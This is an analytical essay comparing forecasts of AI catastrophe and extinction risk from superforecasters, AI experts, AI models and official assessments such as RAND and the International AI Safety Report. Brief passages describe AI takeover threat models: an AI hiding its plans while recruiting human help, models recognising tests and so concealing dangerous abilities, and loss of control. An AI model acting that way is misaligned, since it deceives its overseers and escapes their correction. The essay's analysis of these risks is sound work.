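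Another XPT question depends less on one person's vocabulary. Forecasters estimated when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify it as a machine, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The median for nine AI experts was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100. A public demonstration of such a system before 2030 would fall well outside the superforecasters' range, and one before 2029 would fall outside the experts' range too.

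Some of the more mundane questions may be more useful for the dispute over extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute will also check how many people in rich countries are working or looking for work, and how much of the American economy consists of software and information services. These figures will show whether more capable AI has changed the economy, which many superforecasters doubted it would. Some questions outside AI can't separate the groups. For example, both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030.

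FRI will then be able to score forecasts that looked five to eight years ahead and again compare forecasters' accuracy with their views on extinction risk. If the most accurate forecasters over that longer period share a view of the risk, an official body would have a reason to lean towards that view based on measured accuracy.

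## 2025 and 2026: new panels and AI forecasters

Those questions will not be resolved until 2030. Meanwhile, FRI is collecting new forecasts from a much larger group through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. LEAP started in June 2025 and is due to run until 2028.

### A broader set of experts

FRI's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, lists 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The XPT had 32 AI experts. LEAP also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

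FRI gave more weight to professional standing when it chose experts for LEAP than when it chose them for the XPT, where the main requirement was a willingness to argue for four months. More than half of LEAP's computer scientists and about four-fifths of its economists are professors, and 20 of its industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The policy group includes people from organisations with a strong interest in catastrophic risk, such as GovAI, and from general think tanks such as Brookings. LEAP's members fill in surveys and explain their answers in writing, but they don't debate in teams. This format probably attracts busy people whom the XPT missed, but it also means that nobody has spent months criticising their forecasts.

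Critics of the XPT suspected that the experts' median depended on which experts FRI had found. LEAP's first three surveys suggest that a person's profession makes little difference to their forecasts of the pace of AI progress. FRI compared the four groups of experts on each suitable question and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. Individual experts still disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. Another quarter gave 30% or less. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half of the variation in forecasts to such differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

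Superforecasters and experts gave statistically indistinguishable answers to 69% of the questions about AI progress. Where they differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, the median expert thought driverless cars would make 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster thought 8%.

### A vote share mistaken for a probability

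FRI originally misreported one of LEAP's first results. FRI had described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI, and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each description as the closest to reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which FRI reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

A reader commenting under the announcement objected that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability. If a model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 80% or 90%. The share can also be higher than the probability. Someone who is certain that progress will be slow, but expects 15% of the panel to call it rapid anyway, would answer 15% rather than zero.

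The blogger titotal raised the matter with FRI, which corrected its report and, on 25 November 2025, its announcement. However, an automatically generated summary under the announcement still described the 23% as a chance of rapid progress. Officials who get their figures from summaries could easily repeat the error.

### Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress

In 2022 the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system was 14 years later than the AI experts'. By the spring of 2026, LEAP's superforecasters if anything expected such systems slightly sooner than its experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers LEAP's eighth survey (Wave 8), which ran from 20 April to 11 May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial AI system that does better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical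 occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, meaning that most of the panel agrees by then that it exists. The median member of each group gave that an 80% chance, so the dates are later without the condition. The experts gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 if it comes this century, which makes their overall chance about 40%. Their overall chance reaches 50% in roughly 2057, if it rises evenly between the dates FRI reports.

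The XPT defined its advanced system differently, so the two sets of dates can't be used to measure how far anyone's views moved. For a better measure, FRI asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be to society by 2040. They answered on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which halved the gap.

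The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. But 70% of the superforecasters thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 58% of the experts. Superforecasters may therefore have accepted the experts' view of how quickly AI will advance, but not of how dangerous it will be.

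### Catastrophe forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the dangers directly in Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. Superforecasters evidently give high probabilities to serious harm from AI when the threshold is low enough.

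AI catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity, a far higher threshold. The table below gives the experts' medians. The top row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) and the others from the institute's account of Wave 9.

| Assumed AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
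| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Slow progress here means that AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while rapid progress means that it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. For 2100, the same experts give 2% when told to assume slow progress, close to the 2.13% that the XPT's superforecasters gave in 2022, and 10% when told to assume rapid progress, close to the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave. An official body might want to weight the two rows by the chance of each kind of progress, but it can't use the 23% from LEAP's first survey for this, because that was a share of votes.

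The experts' overall figure for 2100 is 5%, less than half of the 12% from 2022. AI experts may have become less worried, but the two panels were made up of different people, and the XPT's experts could all still believe what they believed in 2022. LEAP's experts also gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, half the 20% that the XPT's experts gave across all fields. Since the two estimates fell by similar proportions, the simplest explanation is that FRI recruited a less worried panel. FRI would have to ask the 2022 experts again to find out whether they have changed their minds.

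FRI also asked superforecasters about AI catastrophe, but its published summary of Wave 9 doesn't give their median answer, which is the number that would matter most for this dispute. Without it, readers can't tell from the summary whether the gap between the groups on that question has narrowed along with their disagreement about AI progress.

Wave 9's questions also cover catastrophe but not extinction, so they don't update the extinction estimates of 0.38% and 3%. In the XPT, extinction estimates were about a fifth to a quarter of catastrophe estimates. Applying that ratio to LEAP's 5% would give an extinction risk of around 1%, but LEAP's experts never judged how likely a catastrophe is to kill everyone.

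### How a looser definition produces 21.5%

LEAP and another large panel from the same period appear to disagree by a factor of about 70. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted for a project based at MIT. The experts included bank risk managers and government policymakers as well as academics, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI. If governments and companies took no new precautions, they put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of them. Their estimate for AI with dangerous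 capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, was 21.5%, while LEAP's median for AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.3%.

Nearly all of this difference could come from how the studies define "catastrophic". In the Delphi study it meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. LEAP's threshold is around 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues first planned a financial threshold of $10 billion, but in a trial run they found that some AI risks already cost more than that every year.

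LEAP's question about lesser harms allows a closer comparison with the Delphi panel because it has the same $100 billion threshold, although it also counts events that kill as few as 50 people. Experts gave a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031. FRI's wording doesn't make clear whether that figure assumes an event happens by 2050. If it does, the overall chance is about 16%. On either reading, the two groups' estimates are of the same order of magnitude when the thresholds are similar.

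The Delphi study's figures are likely to be high for other reasons too. Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few very worried people can raise, while FRI reports medians. Experts rated only the risks they specialised in, and some had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and that their experts have no record as forecasters. They warn against treating the 18 results as 18 separate chances of disaster, because a single event could count under several headings.

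In their introduction, Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the XPT put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That was the AI experts' median, and the sentence leaves out the superforecasters' 0.38%. A civil servant who copied it into an official briefing would have used the experts' estimate without knowing that there was another group.

### Estimates from inside an AI company

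Two public estimates from people at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, are higher than any of the panels' medians for comparable outcomes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a figure of 25% in September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades, while Axios reported it as his "p(doom)", or probability of doom, which can mean anything from extinction to a future that goes very badly. The 25% therefore shouldn't be compared directly with the XPT's 3%. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, was more specific in 2026. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade or so at more than 10%.

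People inside AI companies see new systems before anyone else, and their leaders have lately been good at predicting AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. It would have been fairly accurate to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

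It is less clear that this skill extends to judging the danger. Harford, an economist and columnist, ridicules P(doom) as a number that people make up because the real considerations are too hard to keep track of. That is unfair to anyone who has worked through the considerations, but an outsider can't tell from a single percentage who has. Amodei and Hubinger also chose to work at a company founded on the belief that AI may be extremely dangerous, and newspapers have little reason to report the estimate of a colleague who thinks the risk is negligible. An official body could sensibly ask company staff what they have seen in unreleased models. But if it adopted one executive's percentage, it would lose the main advantage of a panel, which is that individual errors partly cancel out.

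### AI models match superforecasters on short-run questions

Since 2026, AI systems have been a third candidate for deference, besides superforecasters and experts. FRI runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on questions about future events and compares them with superforecasters. Some questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices. Others come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and a typical one was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup.

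*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of AI in October 2025. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028 and the median expert by 2030. By July 2026 several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning.

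Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that FRI had last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, from people working largely alone, and was using statistics to compare those answers with AI systems' answers to different questions. It also noted that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices FRI had shown it, so the model had practically copied them.

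The copying objection also applies to the superforecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked every forecaster on ForecastBench with enough results and found that none had reliably beaten the market price they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, also argued that researchers hadn't yet ruled out luck or information about the outcomes leaking into the tests. But the evidence for AI has kept growing. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cited ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, and concluded that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions.

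This gives AI models the same qualification that superforecasters brought to the XPT, with the same doubt about how much it helps with 2100.

### How AIRO works

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a public dashboard of AI models' forecasts about catastrophe. Every week, each of four models chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources (FRI, 2026). FRI then publishes the median.

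On 10 September the median forecast for AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 19%. All four are higher than the medians of LEAP's experts, who gave 5% for AI catastrophe and 10% for any cause by 2100.

The models' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe for 2050 differed by a factor of five, from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The median of the four estimates was 6%. Since that is the average of the middle two, the other two models must each have given at least 4.5%. Opus 5 was therefore the outlier, and if FRI had used only that model, the dashboard would have shown a lower risk than LEAP. FRI picks the models that score highest on an index of general ability, with at most one from each model family. In September it used two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, a narrow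 range of developers.

FRI also doesn't choose the models for their forecasting ability. The systems that matched superforecasters in July were mostly specialised, and Alexander estimates that general models are about six months behind. That gap is small and may soon disappear.

A more serious doubt is whether the models are good at this kind of question. AIRO includes conditional forecasts, which assume that something else happens first. If AI improves faster than expected over the next six months, the models' estimate of catastrophe by 2030 rises from 0.47% to about 0.67%. But when FRI tested AI models in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The people Alexander interviewed at FRI expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still behind the best superforecasters. FRI is now using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, to test whether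 AI can predict the effects of a decision. Researchers can return to a saved position in the game, change one thing and see what happens.

Alexander also writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it did. Some specialists he spoke to don't think this pattern is a real problem, since good forecasters will sometimes have a run of surprises in the same direction. If it is, AIRO's estimates are probably somewhat too low, because its own models associate faster progress with more risk.

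### Whether the models repeat what people have written

AIRO's forecasts are close to those of the XPT's AI experts, who gave 0.35%, 5% and 12% for the same three dates. They are far from those of the XPT's superforecasters, whose figure for 2100 is about a sixth of AIRO's. The models may have independently reached the experts' earlier view from evidence up to 2026. Their forecasts may instead be anchored to the experts' numbers, which could have come from training data or the web.

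*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. He took the question word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers and didn't let the models search the web. The models' median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who answered the same question had a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%, and the middle nine-tenths of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

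So the models give mostly similar estimates on a question where people disagree. If each model had weighed the arguments separately, their estimates should vary more. Kauk thinks the estimates plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, adjusted by how companies train their models to respond. The models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models' but no higher, and giving a model more time to reason hardly changed its estimate.

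This explanation fits less well with the finding that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk suggests that better models may have better information about their own abilities, but he doesn't claim to have shown this. They may also just have memorized more of the literature on AI risk.

An official body risks counting the same opinion twice. If AIRO's 12.3% is partly derived from the XPT's 12%, it adds little support to the experts' side, and an official who treats superforecasters, experts and AI models as three independent sources will give the experts too much weight. Any estimate the body publishes could also end up in the models' training data and search results, and the models might then appear to confirm it. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether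 they still give similar answers. It would be easier for FRI to start by running AIRO with searches for other people's forecasts blocked, although the models would still retain what they learned in training.

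## What official assessments have done so far

The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, the same year as the XPT. It required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess six threats to human civilisation over the next 30 years: AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes. Congress wanted an estimate of each threat's likelihood where this was "reasonably feasible and credible". The department gave the work to a research centre that the RAND Corporation runs for it.

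Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, gave figures for some of the six risks. An asteroid large enough to devastate the planet hits Earth about once every 10 million years. The chance of a supervolcanic eruption is 6.7 in 100,000 a year, or about one every 15,000 years, and the chance of more than 4°C of warming is below 1%. For nuclear war this century, they reported others' estimates, which ranged from negligible to more than 80%. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and gave no estimate of their own.

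Deep uncertainty is a technical term for a situation where analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, which model to use, what probabilities to put into it or how to value the outcomes. FRI's 2023 study fits this definition well, because after eight weeks its participants still disagreed about which assumptions to start from.

### Two reasons for leaving out a probability

Willis and colleagues explain their decision in a passage headed "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities", and their first reason is a lack of evidence. Structured elicitation, in which researchers question experts methodically, can produce estimates when data are scarce, but Willis and colleagues thought it would probably fall short for very new or poorly understood risks. For the foreseeable future, they would have low confidence in any source's probability for such a risk, which rules out the superforecasters'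 estimate as well as the experts'.

The second reason is that the six risks arise in such different ways that ranking them by probability would hide more information than it conveyed. Willis and colleagues instead described how each disaster might unfold, so that planners could look for places to intervene and test their plans against several scenarios.

The first reason has some support, because the public's estimates fell sharply when FRI changed the question's format. The second makes sense for an agency like FEMA, which can plan evacuations for an eruption or a small asteroid without knowing exactly how likely either is. But the method produced the least for AI. Willis and colleagues listed no way to reduce the severity of an AI catastrophe, and they marked response and recovery "not applicable" because they were too unsure how one would happen. FEMA therefore got no probability for AI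 and little it could use for planning.

Researchers at RAND and elsewhere have continued to use structured elicitation on AI risk since then. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts about the most promising ways to make an AI catastrophe less likely. Their study is compatible with the earlier doubts, because experts can agree that one law would reduce a risk more than another without agreeing on how large the risk is. Saeri and colleagues did publish probabilities, but those figures depended so heavily on the definition of "catastrophic" that they also show why RAND was cautious.

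### Both groups' estimates for nuclear war, but not for AI

RAND had doubts about such estimates but still included some in its assessment. Its chapter on nuclear war has a table of published forecasts, which lists the XPT experts' and superforecasters' medians in separate rows. Some of those figures are below, with the XPT's medians for AI added for comparison.

| XPT question | Experts in the field | Superforecasters | Printed by RAND |
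|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.83% | Both |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 8% | 4% | Both |
| Nuclear extinction by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% | Both |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | Experts' only |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | Neither |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | Neither |

The nuclear war and AI chapters may treat the estimates differently because different members of the team worked on them. The size of the disagreement can't explain the difference, since the experts' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 is 7.4 times the superforecasters' for nuclear war and 7.9 times for AI. The quality of the evidence can't fully explain it either, because Willis and colleagues also considered the true probability of nuclear war unknowable.

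The AI chapter cites three surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimates of the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, were 5%, 5% and 2%. It also describes an unnamed study in which 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. This is almost certainly the XPT, which had 80 experts, 32 of them in AI. If so, the chapter attributes a figure from about 30 AI experts to all 80 participants, and it omits the superforecasters' 0.73%.

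All four numbers came from AI researchers or experts, but the chapter's own conclusions are closer to the superforecasters' view. Willis and colleagues found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take over and disempower humanity within 30 years. They described scenarios in which a highly capable AI might then cause a catastrophe as thought exercises. The footnote to the 30-year judgement cites an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether language models really gain abilities suddenly, but neither subject settles how likely a takeover is.

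Willis and colleagues warn elsewhere that low confidence in an estimate is not the same as low probability, but an official who reads only the summary table could easily take "no compelling evidence" to mean that the risk is tiny. The table gives a precise figure for supervolcanoes and none for AI. That figure, 6.7 in 100,000 a year, implies about a 0.5% chance of a supereruption between 2024 and 2100. Even the XPT's superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about four times as likely, and a supereruption might not kill a tenth of humanity, the XPT's threshold for a catastrophe. The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about how much greater the AI risk was, but both thought it was greater, which the table doesn't show.

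### Whether AI could kill everyone

RAND returned to the subject in 2025 with a study of extinction alone. Its leader, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, had proposed the project himself, so it is weaker evidence of what governments want than the assessment for Congress is. He described the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, noting that forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%. His team doubted that such predictions helped much in making policy or reducing risk.

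The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, and considered nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change as possible means. They concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about and could not happen by accident, but they could not rule it out. An AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the necessary physical systems, get human help while concealing its plans, and keep operating after society collapsed.

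This supports the XPT superforecasters' argument that killing everyone would be logistically hard, but it also weakens any claim that extinction is impossible. It can't settle much of the disagreement over 2100, because the two groups differed mainly on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe at all.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replied that an AI would not need to act quickly once people had permanently lost control of it. Obstacles that seem to prevent extinction in a sudden attack might then only delay it. If that is correct, the probability of extinction depends largely on whether people lose control and what goals the AI has afterwards. Vermeer's team did not estimate either.

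Some of Vermeer's advice doesn't depend on the probability of extinction. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, better monitoring for pandemics and more research on AI safety, all of which would be useful for other reasons. He also argues against halting AI development, saying people should not give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. That argument does depend on the size of the risk, but he gives no probability, so readers can't tell how much risk he is accepting. Someone might accept a 0.38% chance of extinction for those benefits but refuse a 3% chance, or refuse both.

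### Three camps on loss of control

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a regular scientific review of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations. It discusses the possibility of extinction mainly under the heading of "loss of control", where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

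The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious". It accepted expert opinion as some guidance, because there was little research on the risk, but not as a substitute for that research. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), divided expert opinion into three camps. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the consequences could be so severe.

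This describes the disagreement fairly but leaves out how many experts are in each camp. It would be equally accurate whether half of them or only one in a hundred thought loss of control likely. It also doesn't specify what probability counts as "implausible". The XPT's two medians might even belong in the same camp, since someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.38% and someone who puts it at 3% could both describe it as modest but severe enough to deserve attention.

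There was good reason to leave the XPT's medians out here, because loss of control and extinction are different events. The interim report notes that even an irreversible loss of control isn't necessarily catastrophic. The 2025 discussion also concerned the next several years, while the best-known XPT figures run to 2100. But it mentioned that some experts take outcomes as severe as human extinction seriously, and an estimate of extinction risk, with its date and source, would have fitted there.

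*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) soon reused the description, quoting the three camps as its evidence that experts have not reached a consensus. Researchers who consult it for expert opinion in their field would therefore find a summary written for governments, and the passage contains no figures they could check against a survey.

### Forecasts of abilities, but not of loss of control

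Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) made more use of forecasting in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They worked with FRI on forecasts of AI's capabilities and with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress. Bengio writes in the foreword that these should help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes.

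In their executive summary, the writers do not extend this approach to loss of control. They state that current systems lack the capabilities to cause it but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also warn that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, which could hide dangerous abilities. In the fuller discussion, they again say that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly.

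There is a sensible case for using forecasts of AI capabilities but not forecasts of extinction. Events will show by 2030 whether the capability forecasts were accurate, while a forecast of extinction by 2100 may never get a useful score. But this policy gives officials numbers where they least need help choosing between groups. LEAP's experts and superforecasters mostly gave similar answers about AI progress. The XPT's two groups disagreed far more about extinction, and officials can't learn the size of that disagreement from a statement that opinion varies.

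Timing explains part of the omission. Bengio and colleagues covered evidence published before December 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did not ask LEAP's panel its latest questions about AI catastrophe until May 2026. But the XPT's estimates had been public since 2023. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, complains in his foreword to the 2026 report that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk have "limited quantitative benchmarks". The next edition could address this by reporting what each of FRI's groups thinks about catastrophe as well as capabilities.

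Journalists may find the statement about current systems easier to use than the one about disagreement. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) cited the report for the claim that today's systems can't make humanity lose control, then mentioned recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. By then the claim was dated, because Bengio and colleagues had assessed evidence from before December 2025 and companies had since released more capable models. A probability for 2050 or 2100 would also need updating, but readers would be less likely to mistake it for a judgment about the latest chatbot.

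### The United Nations and national governments

The United Nations General Assembly established its own scientific panel in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members in February 2026, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. They come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and will report every year until their terms end in 2029.

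The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns above all that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also warns that by the time policymakers have clear evidence, it may be too late to act on it. Bengio and colleagues call a similar problem the "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting may leave people unprotected.

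At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments not to wait (UN News, 2026). A government could accept that advice whichever XPT group it believed, but it would still have to decide how much to spend and what restrictions to impose. The warning about safeguards doesn't help it choose between a 0.38% risk and a 3% risk. The panel's first full report, expected in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), could describe that disagreement in numbers.

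National governments also pass on international findings. The Australian Department of Industry's web page *International AI safety report 2026*, updated in June 2026, introduces Bengio and colleagues' report to Australian readers, names Australia's representative on the advisory panel, and notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. An official who follows the page to the report's discussion of loss of control will learn that experts are divided into three camps, but not that people chosen for their forecasting record gave a much lower estimate than AI experts did.

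RAND's assessment for Congress comes closest to revealing that difference. Its nuclear table includes both groups, so a careful reader might wonder what the superforecasters thought about AI, but its AI chapter gives only the experts' figures. Vermeer's article gives a range from 0 to 10% with no indication of who made which estimate. A regulator with a 1% limit on extinction risk could not tell from any of these descriptions that the two groups' medians fall on opposite sides of that limit.

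## Deferring to one group or combining them

That regulator could most simply get a single number by deferring, which means adopting one group's estimate because of who its members are, without judging their arguments. People often defer to doctors and structural engineers. Deferring makes sense when advisers have a good record on similar questions, form their views independently and understand what would cause the outcome. Whoever defers also needs some way to tell which advisers are better.

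### Testing the two groups

Neither group has a record of predicting extinction, so any comparison has to rely on other subjects. Clancy, who needed estimates of biological risk for his study of the returns to science, looked for tests of multi-year forecasts by specialists and generalists and found two. In one, academics and superforecasters predicted the effects of development programmes two to nine years later. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters were better at giving ranges that contained the answer. The other tested only specialists, who estimated the chances that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and one happened.

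Clancy takes the second result as a sign that experts overestimate such risks, but it is weak evidence. If the attacks were independent, an expected total of 2.75 would still produce one attack or none about a quarter of the time. The two groups did equally well overall in the XPT's own scores, and the experts did better on AI.

Members of each group probably did not form their estimates independently, because each group is a small community whose members read each other's work. Clancy also suspects that temperament affects the forecasts. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Since AI has nothing to do with asteroids, he infers that a general bias affects both forecasts, and he thinks the experts are more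 likely to have it. Pessimists may be drawn to studying catastrophe, but he sees no reason why undue optimists would win forecasting tournaments.

But he compares worried people with unworried people, and the two professions gave almost the same median for extinction from natural causes. The worried third may also have been closer to the truth. The eruption rate in RAND's assessment implies about a 0.5% chance of a supereruption by 2100. If one in four supereruptions killed a tenth of humanity, the worried third's 0.14% would be about right and 0.01% would be far too low.

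Superforecasters and AI experts each understand some of the possible causes of extinction, but few people in either group could say whether an engineered disease would reach every inhabited island.

It is still hard to tell who forecasts long-run risk better. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk. Clancy instead uses reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' answers. Among superforecasters, the fifth with the best scores put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. He reasons that people who can predict their opponents' answers probably understand their opponents' arguments. That may be so, but people can predict others' answers without knowing which answers are right.

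Clancy puts the chance that the superforecasters are right at about 3 in 4, especially about extinction. The XPT's benchmark results support giving the experts 72% of the weight, but only on AI progress. Either figure is a reasonable starting point, and neither comes close to justifying complete deference to one group.

### Dividing the question

An official body could instead ask each kind of specialist about the part they know. In its 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two sides disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult. AI experts could estimate the timing, where they have a measured lead, and AI safety researchers could estimate how often dangerous goals would develop. Superforecasters could estimate how governments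 and companies would respond. Specialists in disease, weapons and food supply could judge whether anyone would survive.

The body would then multiply the answers. All the probabilities below are invented.

| Step | Who estimates it | Estimate | If each is half as high | If each is twice as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes capable enough by 2100 | AI experts | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| It pursues goals that endanger humanity | AI safety researchers | 20% | 10% | 40% |
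| Society fails to stop it | Superforecasters | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Nobody survives | Disease, weapons and food specialists | 30% | 15% | 60% |
| **Extinction** | | **0.6%** | **0.04%** | **9.6%** |

The weakness of the method is that errors multiply too. Each specialist in this example is wrong by at most a factor of two, which would be impressive on such questions, yet the highest possible result is 256 times the lowest. Both XPT medians fall between them. If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel out, and the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about four in either direction, which still gives a range from 0.15% to 2.4%.

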